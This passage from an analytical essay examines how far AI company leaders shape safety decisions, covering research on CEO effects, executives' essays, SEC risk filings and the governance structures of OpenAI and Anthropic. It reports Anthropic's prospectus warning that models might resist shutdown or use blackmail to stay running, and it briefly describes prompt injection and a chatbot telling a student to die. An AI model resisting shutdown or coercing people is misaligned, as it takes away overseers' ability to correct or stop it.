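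The estimated effect also depends heavily on the method, and the headline figure of about 30 percent is at the top of a wide range. Multilevel modeling gave 22.3 percent, while the traditional method gave 12.7 percent. The effect fell to 6.8 percent when the researchers counted only the part that 48 chief executives carried with them from one company to another.

Two further comparisons fit the idea that executives matter more when they have more room to choose. The effect was 32.7 percent in industries where executives have wide discretion and 27.0 percent in those where they have little. It was 32.9 percent at companies whose new chief executives inherited plenty of spare resources and 27.0 percent at those where resources were tight. Executives still made a clear difference where discretion was low or resources were tight.

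The chief executive mattered less for harmful conduct than for good works. For KLD's list of concerns alone, the CEO effect fell to 21.2 percent, and industry accounted for 13.5 percent. Holding back a dangerous AI model is more like avoiding harm than giving to charity, so 21.2 percent is probably the better guide to the CEO effect.

Ownership also seems to matter, though in theory the effect could go either way. The chief executive of a private company, one not listed on a stock exchange, escapes quarterly earnings targets and much regulation. But he may also have less cash and a few powerful owners who can quickly overrule him. *Does the CEO effect on performance differ in private versus public firms?* (Quigley, Chirico and Baù, 2022) compared 1,501 large private companies and 178 large public ones in Sweden between 1997 and 2013. The CEO effect on return on assets was 23.8 percent in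 the private companies and 16.6 percent in the public ones. In 174 pairs matched by industry, size and profitability, the gap was wider, at 27.6 percent against 16.4 percent.

Quigley and colleagues compared different companies, not the same companies before and after a listing, and did not claim that ownership causes the difference. Executives who want more freedom to make decisions may be the ones who keep their companies private. The finding therefore does not establish that Amodei has had less influence since Anthropic went public in November 2026.

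*The Effect of Managers on Systematic Risk* finds that individual managers have more effect on a company's exposure to swings in the overall stock market when the company is smaller or lacks an independent board. The board result is what we would expect if independent directors limit how far managers can impose their own preferences.

### Managers who change companies

If a manager behaves the same way at two companies, the behavior is more likely to be his own. Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, looked for such patterns among about 500 senior managers who had each spent at least three years at two or more large American companies. Their data covered about 600 companies between 1969 and 1999. They predicted each company's decisions from its own history, the year and its financial condition, then checked whether knowing who these managers were improved the predictions.

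| Decision or result | Variance explained without managers | With managers |
|---|---|---|
| Capital investment | 91% | 96% |
| Number of acquisitions | 25% | 36% |
| Research and development | 78% | 83% |
| Dividends | 65% | 72% |
| Debt | 39% | 41% |
| Return on assets | 72% | 77% |

These figures already include the correction for extra variables. Managers differed most in how readily they made acquisitions. Those who bought more companies also tended to spend less on equipment and research.

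Bertrand and Schoar warned that they had not measured managers' causal effect on company policy, because companies do not hire at random. A manager might impose his style on a company whose board is too weak to stop him. Or a board that has already decided to expand might hire someone known for expanding. The company's policy changes when the manager arrives in both cases, but the policy comes from him only in the first.

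In *Revisiting managerial “style”*, Jarosiewicz and Ross (2023) later tried to reproduce these patterns and mostly found weaker ones. They then randomly reassigned managers in the data to companies where those managers had never worked. The false pairings generally produced effects as strong as the real ones, even though the managers could not have influenced those companies. Managerial style may still exist, but the original method cannot reliably detect it in financial statements.

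Researchers can get better evidence from experiences that managers did not choose, such as starting a career in a recession. Schoar and Zuo found that chief executives who started in recessions run companies more conservatively and invest less. A board hiring a chief executive decades later is also unlikely to pick him because he started in a recession, so the finding supports the view that a leader's past shapes his decisions.

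There are also theoretical reasons to expect larger personal differences in a field like AI. In *Managerial Style and Attention*, Dessein and Santos model how managers use limited attention. In a simple environment, managers have enough attention to make up for their weaknesses, but in a complex one they concentrate on what they already know best, so small differences in expertise can lead to very different decisions. By this logic, a chief executive who came from research might study an AI model's test results closely and leave the finances to others, while one who came from investing might do the reverse.

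### Overconfidence

The economists Ulrike Malmendier and Geoffrey Tate looked for overconfidence in how chief executives handle their own money. Companies often pay executives in stock options, which are rights, usually lasting ten years, to buy shares at a fixed price. An executive cannot sell these options, and his salary and reputation already depend on the company. Once the share price rises far above the fixed price, a cautious person would normally buy the shares, sell them and invest the money elsewhere.

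Malmendier and Tate classified a chief executive as overconfident if he had ever kept an option into its final year when the share price was at least 40 percent above the option's fixed purchase price. Those who held on did not generally beat the market, which suggests they were not acting on information that investors lacked.

In a 2008 study of large American companies between 1980 and 1994, Malmendier and Tate found that overconfident chief executives had 65 percent higher odds of making an acquisition. If an ordinary chief executive had a 20 percent chance of buying another company in a given year, an overconfident one would have about a 29 percent chance. Investors also reacted worse to deals by overconfident chief executives. Bertrand and Schoar noted that an early paper by Malmendier and Tate had not separated the effects of managers from those of their companies, and that a later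 one followed managers who moved between companies.

Founders may be especially prone to overconfidence. In 2017, Joon Mahn Lee, Byoung-Hyoun Hwang and Hailiang Chen compared founders with other chief executives at American companies in the S&P 1500 share index. The founders used more optimistic language on Twitter and in calls with investors, and they more often issued earnings forecasts that turned out too high. They also held on to their options in the way Malmendier and Tate had described.

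Optimistic language could be salesmanship, but a chief executive gains little from a forecast that soon proves wrong, and holding on to options puts his own money at risk. However, the comparison cannot show whether confidence helps, because it covers only founders whose companies grew large and leaves out those who were just as confident and failed.

An overconfident AI leader might overrate his staff's ability to contain a dangerous model or his company's chance of winning a race, and either mistake would encourage him to move faster. But these studies measured acquisitions and forecasts, and none tested how overconfident executives handle hazards to the public.

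The option test would also be hard to apply to the AI leaders. Founders mostly own shares rather than options, and they may keep them for the voting rights. Shares are also difficult to sell before a company goes public, so a founder who holds on to them may have had little choice.

### Why the AI leaders fall outside the data

Most of these studies leave out people like the heads of AI companies. Researchers who compare successive chief executives drop any company that has had only one, because they cannot separate that person's influence from the company's other characteristics. Anthropic and Meta have each had the same chief executive since they were founded. Hambrick and Quigley's method requires a predecessor, which founders don't have. Bertrand and Schoar's requires executives who have worked at two large companies. Founders may have more influence than the executives in these datasets,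 but the standard methods cannot measure it.

Beliefs also affect who becomes the chief executive of an AI company. Someone who believes that AI will transform civilization is more likely to start one, and investors are more likely to fund founders who are convincing. Beliefs that look unusual among executives in general may therefore be common among people who could plausibly have led an AI company. If so, replacing one AI leader with another from that group would change less than the CEO effect suggests.

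In a laboratory experiment, people who wanted to be in charge did worse as managers than people chosen by lottery. Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2025), in *How Do You Identify a Good Manager?*, randomly assigned managers to several teams and allowed for each person's individual skill. An earlier version of the paper, *How Do You Find a Good Manager?* (2024), attributed the result partly to overconfidence, especially about social skills. Running a small team in a laboratory is very different from running a company, where investors and boards also screen candidates. But the random assignment makes this stronger evidence of cause and effect than any of the company studies.

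Even if every AI company had changed its leader, there would be too few results to measure a CEO effect reliably. Suppose six companies each had two chief executives over ten years, giving 60 annual results. If those results were pure noise, the traditional method would still find a CEO effect of about 10 percent on average. One time in 20, it would find an effect above 20 percent, which is as large as many published estimates.

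The CEO effect measures differences between chief executives, so it can also be zero when they have plenty of freedom but all make the same choice. The leaders of the four companies all endorsed a slower pace on September 12, so a variance decomposition of that decision would have found no CEO effect, whether they acted from conviction or under pressure.

Finally, profits are a poor guide to safety because they reflect the sales lost to a delay but not the accident it prevented. A chief executive who accepts a 1 percent chance of catastrophe every year has about a 90 percent chance of going ten years without one. His profits over that time may well look better than those of a more careful rival, and researchers who judge executives by profit would then count his recklessness as good performance.

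## What AI leaders say in essays, filings and surveys

Company records reveal little about the heads of AI companies, but several of these leaders have explained their beliefs at length in public. If their beliefs are unusual, their writing should differ from other executives' writing. It should also help predict what their companies do if those beliefs drive decisions.

### Fourteen essays

In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined essays by people who decide how to fund and build AI. He assessed how far the essays express this doctrine, his term for an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to social problems.

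He began with 19 people: twelve chief executives or technology chiefs at the chipmaker Nvidia and the five companies that led the market for generative AI, five venture capitalists whose firms had invested in OpenAI or Anthropic, and Zuckerberg and Musk. In March 2025 he found 32 blog posts, op-eds and book chapters by these people that were at least 750 words long and had appeared since 2017. He kept two texts each from the seven who had written most on the subject: Altman, Amodei, Pichai, Microsoft AI head Mustafa Suleyman, and the investors Marc Andreessen, Vinod Khosla and Hemant Taneja. Hassabis and Musk had published nothing that qualified.

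Pérez-Urbina labeled individual sentences as supporting or opposing the doctrine, gave central claims double weight, and adjusted for the length of the text. In his worked example, a 2,000-word text has six sentences that present technology as the driver of progress (weight 2) and four that put efficiency first (weight 1). That is three and two sentences per thousand words, which gives 3 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 8 points. The author's replies to critics add 2 points and the opposing sentences subtract 5, so the text scores 8 + 2 − 5 = 5, which counts as favorable to the doctrine.

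The texts were moderately favorable on average but varied widely. Altman's *The Intelligence Age* and both Andreessen texts were strongly favorable, while Amodei's 2023 remarks on Anthropic's safety policy were the most strongly opposed. Altman and Amodei sell similar products in the same market, so their commercial position alone does not explain why they write so differently. Their beliefs may differ, or Anthropic may have found that caution distinguishes it from OpenAI.

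In 13 of the 14 texts, the author acknowledged a risk and then managed it, justified it or resolved it in technology's favor. The exception was a manifesto by Andreessen, who acknowledged no risks. In his abstract, Pérez-Urbina describes acknowledging risk as a prelude to technological solutions, but his count also includes authors who argued that the benefits outweighed a risk or that critics had exaggerated it.

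This finding cannot show that AI leaders are unusual, because Pérez-Urbina did not examine executives in other industries. The head of a drug company who mentions a side effect will probably also explain how the company deals with it. The scoring also counts a technical fix as a sign of devotion to technology, although a cautious leader might want one too. Anthropic gave better safeguards as the reason for its November delay, and an essay promising them would have earned points for the doctrine.

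Five of the seven authors scored higher in their later text than in their earlier one. If each author were equally likely to move up or down, five or more would rise about 23 percent of the time, so this is weak evidence of a trend. Altman moved from moderately to extremely favorable within a year. Pichai argued for regulating AI in 2020 and celebrated a "golden age of innovation" in 2025, writing for a summit that promoted innovation. Pérez-Urbina warned that such differences may reflect the audience and the occasion, and that his scores do not measure what anyone believes.

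Pérez-Urbina did find one statement that the whole group could have endorsed, a March 2023 open letter calling for an immediate pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model. Eighteen of the 19 did not sign, which he took as evidence that they disagreed with putting safety first, though some may have objected only to the proposed pause. Musk signed but launched xAI the same year, so the signatures did not predict which of them would next enter the race.

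### How technology founders differ from other elites

Older studies of technology founders have comparison groups. David Broockman, Greg Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and chief executives of technology companies for *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites* (2019) and compared their answers with those of campaign donors and the general public. The entrepreneurs tended to favor redistribution, liberal social policies and globalization but oppose regulation of business, a combination rare among other economic elites. The researchers attributed this combination partly to the entrepreneurs' underlying values.

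An AI leader with these views is therefore a fairly typical technology founder. Amodei's request that Congress give the government power to stop his own company's work is more unusual, which makes it more interesting than his optimism about technology.

*A class for itself?* (Brockmann, Drews and Torpey, 2021) examined the tweets and charity websites of the 100 richest people in technology. They expressed a more meritocratic worldview than American Twitter users in general. They often promised to make the world a better place, but no more than other extremely rich people did. A sense of mission may therefore be a poor way to distinguish AI leaders from other wealthy philanthropists.

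Both studies predate ChatGPT, and neither tested whether people's stated values predicted their decisions about dangerous products. The founders also gave up nothing by answering a survey or posting a tweet.

### Warnings with legal consequences

Companies have to be more careful in documents they file with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets. A public company must list its most significant risks in an annual report called a 10-K. If the list is false or incomplete, the SEC can penalize the company, shareholders can sue, and executives can face criminal charges.

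*Are Companies Taking AI Risks Seriously?* (Uberti-Bona Marin, Rijsbosch and colleagues, 2025) searched more than 30,000 of these reports from over 7,000 companies. The share of companies that listed a risk from AI rose from 4 percent for 2020 to 43 percent for 2024, by which time such a warning was no longer a sign of unusual beliefs. About a quarter of all companies listed AI as a risk without mentioning it when describing their own business. The paper also examined the AI passages of 50 companies closely. Most concerned lawsuits, regulation and competition, and many were generic.

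These priorities follow from the law, which requires companies to disclose what a reasonable investor would consider important. Harm to other people counts only if it could cost the company. *Whose Risks Count?* (Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues, 2026) tested how much harm this leaves out. It sorted 9,001 incidents in which AI systems had hurt someone into 24 types of risk and compared them with the filings of 328 companies that had built or used the systems. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 did most of the sorting and closely matched a human coder on the samples the researchers checked.

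For 1,901 incidents, the researchers had filings from both before and after the harm. In half of them, the company didn't disclose that type of risk in either filing. Companies disclosed the relevant risk for 67 percent of system failures, such as errors and security breaches, but for only 2 percent of harms to society, such as damage to the news media or to democracy.

In November 2024, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search engine cut traffic to independent Turkish news outlets by 60 to 80 percent. Alphabet, Google's parent company, disclosed the type of risk involved in the chatbot incident in its filings before and after the incidents, but neither filing disclosed the type of risk that affected the news outlets.

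Warnings and harms probably overlap less than these figures suggest, because almost half of the valid matches rely on a general sentence about the company's AI as a whole. Companies reported fewer than 2 percent of the incidents, and only about 1 percent of incidents led a company to add details of what had happened to its warning.

A filing therefore indicates what a company's lawyers think could hurt shareholders. It may omit harms to society that worry the company's leader a great deal. But human extinction would also kill the shareholders, so even a narrow reading of the law gives a company that considers extinction possible a reason to mention it.

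### Anthropic's prospectus beside its leaders' essays

Before first selling shares to the public, a company must file a prospectus describing its business and risks. Anthropic filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) on October 26, and on the cover it gives its public benefit as "the responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI for the long-term benefit of ...". It also told investors that it takes a "different approach from that of a typical company", according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

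The risk section of Anthropic's IPO filing is unusual. Anthropic warns that advanced AI without enough safeguards and oversight could "pose catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" (Boston 25 News, *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*). It also wrote that models might "resist shutdown" or use blackmail to stay in operation (CBS News, *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*). David Hsu, a professor at the Wharton business school, told CBS News that this was "not an ordinary technology risk".

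The prospectus looks restrained, however, next to what Anthropic's leaders publish elsewhere. In September, according to Boston 25 News, Amodei warned that in six months to a year an AI system leading a swarm of agents might be able to seize control of the whole internet. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the AI newsletter thezvi, found that the filing mentioned existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice, and mostly treated alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, as an ordinary technical matter. He concluded that the company was playing down both the danger and its own willingness to pay for safety, to sound as normal as possible. This is one commentator's interpretation, and he was comparing Anthropic with its own rhetoric, while reporters were comparing it with other companies going public.

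The contrast is sharper on automated research. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in an Anthropic essay that Claude models were writing more than 80 percent of the code the company added to its systems. Favaro and Clark expected this to lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems design, build and train their own successors. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic urged an industrywide pause at the same time.

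In an October filing, Anthropic repeated to investors part of this warning, which the public had heard as a reason to pause. It said AI could progress "beyond our ability to evaluate and safeguard new models", and that flaws passed from one model to the next could be "difficult to detect or remediate". But by Mowshowitz's reading, recursive self-improvement is also the core of the business plan in the filing, and Anthropic tells investors that the company will lose to its rivals without it.

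A leader could sincerely believe both the June essay and the prospectus. In the race models, someone who would welcome a joint halt still has reason to race if nobody has agreed to one. The essay is therefore a guide to what Anthropic would do under an agreement, but if there is none, the prospectus is a better guide.

Anthropic also acknowledged that its safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors that do ...", a line quoted in Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*. Mowshowitz concluded from the filing that Anthropic would give embedded evaluators from outside the company ongoing, employee-level access to its models and staff, whatever its rivals did, but that the rest of Amodei's September plan for slowing AI development would have to wait for the whole industry to act.

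Anthropic's November delay, announced five weeks after the filing, was somewhat more cautious than Mowshowitz had expected from the prospectus. But OpenAI had already delayed its own work, so Anthropic was not quite slowing down alone, and one delay is not enough to show which document better predicts Anthropic's conduct.

Legal liability does not make every line of a prospectus equally credible. An investor who loses money has a weaker case if the company warned about the danger in advance, so lawyers have good reason to include even remote risks. Jay Ritter, who studies public offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS News that companies commonly list a wide range of risks before going public. Anthropic's admission that safety may slow it down is more informative than the number of warnings, because it gives investors a specific reason to prefer a competitor.

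*Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the filing also lists Amodei's own reputation as a risk. He and his co-founders control just over half of the votes on ordinary matters, so investors have reason to care about him. But a leader's reputation can affect sales and relations with the government even if another person in the job would make the same decisions. The warning therefore shows that Amodei matters to the business, but not that his beliefs determine what it does.

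### SpaceX, Alphabet and Meta

SpaceX, the rocket company that owns xAI, went public in June 2026. Its prospectus devoted 38 of more than 250 pages to risks, or about 15 percent, while Anthropic's devoted 93 of 335, or 28 percent. SpaceX's 38 pages also covered risks from rockets and satellites, so fewer than 38 were about AI.

The large difference in length between Anthropic's and SpaceX's warnings is easier to explain by their businesses than by their leaders' fears. Anthropic gets almost all its revenue from AI, while SpaceX has other ways to make money. Musk has said since 2014 that AI could threaten humanity's existence, so if the length reflected a leader's fears, SpaceX's warning should have been much closer to Anthropic's.

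The length of a risk section is a crude measure. Mills (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks*, counted 69,800 words of risks in Anthropic's prospectus and 15,600 in Meta's, but Meta (then Facebook) went public in 2012, a decade before ChatGPT. Quantinuum, which makes quantum computers, wrote 50,400 words, so a company can write a very long risk section without building the technology that Amodei warns about.

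Alphabet and Meta now describe their AI risks in annual reports, but the examples that Allmendinger and colleagues discuss are much narrower than Anthropic's. In January 2026 Meta warned of "prompt injection, errors, and other issues related to AI agents", which it presented as possible problems rather than ones that had already occurred. Prompt injection is an attack that hides instructions in material an AI system reads.

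Hassabis, Altman and Amodei all signed a public statement in 2023 that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority. Hassabis runs Google DeepMind but not its parent company, Alphabet, which earns most of its revenue from advertising. Alphabet's annual report covers that whole business, so it is a poor guide to his beliefs. Meta's report is a better guide to the beliefs of Zuckerberg, who is both founder and chief executive, but Meta also depends on advertising and has similar reasons to concentrate on product failures and lawsuits.

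### Whether warnings are a form of selling

Anthropic published its June essay as it prepared to go public, which makes the accusation of "doom marketing" hard to dismiss. The State of AI, a website about the industry, has responded to the same accusation about a comment by an employee, Anthropic's alignment lead. It argues that no bank selling shares wants alarming headlines about its client just before the sale, and that companies normally pay to suppress them. That is a fair point about whether the company planned his remarks, but a weaker one about essays the company chose to publish.

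Investors became less enthusiastic before the offering. Anthropic's estimated value fell from $2 trillion in mid-August to roughly $1.5 trillion in late October, according to Yeni Şafak. But over the same period its quarterly growth had slowed from 145 to 45 percent and cheaper models were becoming more popular, so the fall is weak evidence that the warnings deterred investors. Investors still bought the shares in November, after the risks had been disclosed.

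Investors had some reason to ignore the risk of extinction. Mowshowitz remarked that Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically if the company killed everyone. The same is true of every other investment, so a shareholder gains nothing by selling Anthropic shares because of that risk. A warning about extinction may therefore deter investors less than a warning about slow growth. Disclosing a risk can even protect the share price. Allmendinger and colleagues cite research by Jiang and others, who found that prices react less to an AI incident when the company had already disclosed the risk.

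A warning could also hurt the company by leading to regulation. Anthropic listed "sweeping regulatory responses" to an accident among the threats to its business, and frightening the public makes such responses more likely. But if safety measures put Anthropic behind less careful competitors, a law that forced everyone to adopt them would remove the disadvantage. A leader could therefore ask for that law out of fear of a catastrophe or purely for profit.

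The rules a company proposes are better evidence of its motives than the fact that it asks for regulation. A company using regulation to hurt its rivals would prefer rules that it already meets and they do not. Amodei's request that Congress let the government halt dangerous models fits this strategy less well, because Anthropic builds some of the most capable models and would be among the first companies affected. Still, Anthropic gives up nothing by asking unless Congress agrees.

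Economists call an act a costly signal if it requires a sacrifice that someone without the claimed motive would be unlikely to make. Few of these essays, surveys and filings meet that standard. Delaying a model comes closer, especially for Anthropic, because more than 80 percent of its revenue in the quarter before the offering came from models less than six months old.

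## Who holds the power on paper

A chief executive can hold back a profitable model or release a dangerous one only if the people with the power to dismiss or stop him choose not to. Charters, share classes and agreements with state officials determine who those people are, and who would win if everyone insisted on their legal rights. These documents don't account for loyalty, persuasion or money, any of which may matter more in a crisis.

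OpenAI and Anthropic have each added a mission guardian to the usual chain of shareholders, directors and chief executive. This is a person or body that investors did not appoint and that can override them for the sake of the company's stated mission. Alphabet, Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company DeepSeek have no such guardian, and founders or a parent company control their AI work.

### OpenAI and its foundation

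OpenAI started in 2015 as a nonprofit and later raised money through a commercial arm that the nonprofit controlled. In October 2025 it turned that arm into a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept control and holds 26 percent of the shares, as Stokel-Walker reports in *Who Has the Power to Stop an AI Company?* (2026).

OpenAI could not make this change alone. American law reserves a charity's assets for its charitable purpose, and state attorneys general can sue to protect them. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, so the attorneys general of both states reviewed the plan. They agreed not to oppose it on certain conditions, which OpenAI accepted in writing.

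Under its memorandum with California's attorney general, the Foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company. It would keep this power for as long as the agreement stood, even if OpenAI issued enough new shares to halve the Foundation's 26 percent stake. Ellen Aprill, an emerita professor of tax law at Loyola Law School, told Stokel-Walker that this arrangement protects the mission better than earlier proposals, which would have left the nonprofit mainly handing out grants.

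OpenAI also agreed that its directors must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when they decide questions of safety and security. A director who thought a model too dangerous but approved it for the revenue would break this rule, though that would be hard to prove unless he had put his reasoning in writing.

The Safety and Security Committee of the Foundation's board has the most direct power over releases. It can require changes to safety procedures, and it can halt a release even if the model meets the company's safety thresholds. Because the company writes those thresholds, a committee bound by them could only hold managers to standards the company had chosen.

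Altman, or someone he designates, makes the original decision on whether a model is safe enough to release. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework contains its published rules on which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do when it finds them. Under these rules, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a model's risks and recommends safeguards before that decision is made. The committee can halt a release, but its approval is not required. If its members hear about a problem too late or cannot agree on what to do, Altman's decision stands.

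Many of the Foundation's directors also sit on the commercial board. A director who approved a release in one role might have to reverse that decision in the other. Aprill doubted that such directors could ignore the money, saying it was "hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits".

The overlap lets directors who sit on both boards learn about a model early and question the staff who built it. A wholly separate board would know only what managers chose to tell it. OpenAI has tried to get some of this benefit without the conflict. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the Foundation's board. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher and one of the first trustees of the trust set up to protect Anthropic's mission, joined the Foundation's board in September 2026 and attends the commercial board's meetings as a nonvoting observer.

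Even a Foundation board with no overlap would have a financial interest in releases. If a model added $5 billion to the company's value, as in the earlier example, the Foundation's stake would grow by $1.3 billion. Its directors could not keep this money, which would go to charitable work. But people who run a foundation usually want it to have more to give away, and they can picture grants more easily than an accident that might never happen.

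Altman has little legal protection against dismissal. The commercial board can remove him, and the Foundation appoints all of that board's members, so shareholders who support him could not elect directors to keep him in the job. The board that dismissed him in November 2023 also had the legal power to do so, but he returned within days.

OpenAI could also try to renegotiate its October 2025 agreement with the attorneys general. In June, Fortune (2026) quoted a prediction that the company might ask them to modify it if the structure made it hard to go public at a reasonable valuation. These elected officials would then decide how much power the Foundation kept. They could refuse, but they would be negotiating with one of California's most valuable companies.

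### Anthropic's special shares

Anthropic has no parent foundation. It divides control by issuing five kinds of shares, two of which consist of a single share each. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* describes the arrangement in the amended prospectus:

| Class | Main holders | Votes | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors and the founders | One per share, together 49.9% of general votes | Yes |
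| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters | No |
| N | Business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Yes |

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of financially disinterested trustees meant to protect the company's mission, can elect and remove four of the seven directors. Anthropic phased in this power. Under the original plan, described in the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, the Trust would choose one of five directors, then two, and eventually three. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* tied each step to the passage of time or the amount of money raised.

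In October 2026, four of the Trust's five seats were filled. *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists the members as Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organization and chairs the Trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, the former chairman of the Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. Bernanke had joined in June and Stubbs in October.

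Anthropic told investors that it intends the trustees to have expertise in AI safety, among other fields, but none of these four became known for work in that field. Mowshowitz concluded in thezvi that the Trust looks like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety. This matters more if the trustees have to judge whether a director was right to accept management's account of a dangerous test result than if they only have to choose sensible directors.

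The trustees cannot bind the company to that judgment. Anthropic's prospectus expressly denies them authority over daily management or strategy, according to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026). They can give advice and change the directors, but they cannot dismiss Amodei themselves, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. To remove him, they would have to act through the board.

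By default, a Delaware board acts by a majority of the directors present at a meeting. Dismissing Amodei would take four votes if all seven directors attended, and still four if he left the room. The Trust's four directors could therefore dismiss him without any other votes, but only if they all agreed. If one of them and the founders' directors sided with Amodei, the Trust would have to replace its dissenting director and ask the board to vote again. The fifth trustee's seat could matter here, because four trustees deciding by majority could split two against two.

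The founders hold the other special share through a company called Founder LLC. The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a Reuters report on a September draft of the filing, said this share and the Class A shares would together elect three directors: Dario Amodei; his sister Daniela, Anthropic's president and board chair; and one person the company had yet to name. The founders' share carries 50.1 percent of these votes, so they can fill all three seats without other shareholders' support. Wise (2026) likewise says in *Anthropic IPO Live* that nobody will be able to outvote Amodei and his six co-founders.

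Each of the seven founders has one vote on how to use the founders' share, so Amodei needs three others to agree with him. If the founders cannot reach a majority, the share's votes split the same way as the Class A votes. All seven founders cannot tie on a yes-or-no question, but they could tie if one abstained or left. The public shareholders, who normally cannot affect the result, would then decide it.

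This control hardly depends on how much of Anthropic the founders own. The amended prospectus lists about 1.7 billion Class A shares for the seven of them, counting some options and other rights. Anthropic has put 846.8 million non-voting shares, about 5 percent of the company, into a charitable fund, which implies a total of roughly 17 billion shares, so the founders own about a tenth of the company. If they give away 80 percent of their holdings, as they have pledged, they would own about 2 percent and still hold 50.1 percent of the vote.

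A founder can lose their place in the LLC by selling too many shares, quitting, dying or being removed for cause. But Lichtenberg reports that each could give away 98 percent of their shares and keep a say. If a release added $5 billion to Anthropic's value, the seven founders together would gain about $500 million before fulfilling their pledge and $100 million afterwards. The pledge therefore weakens their personal financial reason to hurry, but it also means they would lose less if an accident wrecked the company.

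The structure makes Anthropic a "controlled company" under Nasdaq rules, which exempts it from some requirements for independent directors. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, Anthropic is using this exemption to put Daniela Amodei, a senior executive, on the board's nominating committee. She can therefore help choose candidates for the board that supervises her and her brother, though she cannot stop the Trust from filling its four seats. The audit and pay committees consist entirely of independent directors.

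### Who can undo the Trust

An oversight body's power depends on how hard it is to remove. From the start, Anthropic's rules allowed a sufficiently large supermajority of stockholders to change its Long-Term Benefit Trust and the Trust's powers without the trustees' consent. This was the rule before the company went public. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, discussed this provision and noted that the company and groups of large, long-standing stockholders could enforce the Trust's terms. The investors whom the Trust was supposed to be able to override could therefore enforce its terms and, with enough votes, weaken it.

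The argument for the override was that the trustees have no money at stake and no shareholders to answer to, so an incompetent or eccentric body might otherwise be impossible to remove. Lawyers who described the original design called the override a "failsafe" that protected stockholders. But it also works against good trustees who insist on an expensive delay.

Even interested readers found the details hard to follow. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, which examined an earlier version of the charter, found that two of its articles seemed to conflict, but suspected a misreading. It interpreted another clause to mean that the Trust's stock would exist forever unless the Trust decided otherwise, which the writer found "crazy". In June 2026, Fortune described a paper on mission guardians that considered Anthropic's model better than OpenAI's but cautioned that a supermajority of investors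 could still end the Trust.

Going public reduced the power of outside investors. The founders' share leaves everyone else with at most 49.9 percent of general votes, so outsiders can no longer form a majority of those votes without the founders. Large partners such as Amazon and Google mainly hold non-voting stock.

The founders gained power over the Trust. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that they can overrule it if the employees join them. Employees vote on such special matters through Class E shares, which Anthropic allots almost entirely in proportion to the stock each employee has pledged to charity. Stokel-Walker describes any change to the structure as very difficult because it needs substantial agreement from several parties.

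How hard it would be to end the Trust depends on the size of the majorities required. Suppose it took two-thirds of general votes and the employees' consent. The founders would need another 16.6 percentage points, or about a third of the votes that their special share does not carry. If it took 85 percent, they would need about 70 percent of those votes. The Class A shares they own would provide some of what they need. A united group of founders would probably succeed at two-thirds if employees agreed, but a few large funds could block them at 85 percent.

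The employee vote could let staff settle a dispute between Amodei and the Trust. Employees who pledged a lot of stock probably care about Anthropic's mission, and many must have joined early to own that much. They may also trust the founders more than trustees they rarely meet. We can't tell from the weighting which side they would take in a dispute about safety, since both sides would claim to defend the mission.

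The founders' special share disappears when fewer than three of them have remained in the LLC for 90 days, and the employee shares expire with it. The Trust's share has no expiry date, so the Trust would then face no founder majority and no employee class. Anthropic would also divide its board into three groups serving three-year terms, which would slow a hostile takeover because a buyer could not replace every director at once. If the Trust's share also ceased to exist, the directors would still have to respect the company's public benefit purpose.

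But Mowshowitz expects the founders to keep control until well after Anthropic thinks AI will have transformed the world. If the company's forecasts are right, the Trust will be strongest after the founders have made the most important decisions.

### Founders and parent companies in control

Like Anthropic, many technology companies have more than one class of stock. Dual-class stock lets a company sell shares to the public while a small group keeps most of the votes. Lichtenberg cites figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter showing that 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class. Among all companies that went public that year, 41 percent did, compared with about 10 percent over the previous four and a half decades.

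Ritter also found that since 1980, technology companies with dual-class stock beat comparable stocks by about 19 percentage points in their first three years on the market, while those with a single class trailed by 2.4 points. Founder control may have helped, but investors accept weaker voting rights most readily at companies they are eager to own. Strong companies could therefore be more likely to have dual-class stock even if it didn't improve their results.

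At Meta, Zuckerberg is chief executive and chairman, and he holds a majority of the votes through shares that carry ten votes each. Other shareholders can propose changes but cannot win without him. The Straits Times reports that Meta resisted shareholder activists on children's safety for years before agreeing in August 2026 to pay up to $18 billion to resolve concerns about the issue. The settlement suggests that outside legal pressure could cost Meta a great deal of money even when shareholder votes could not change what the company did.

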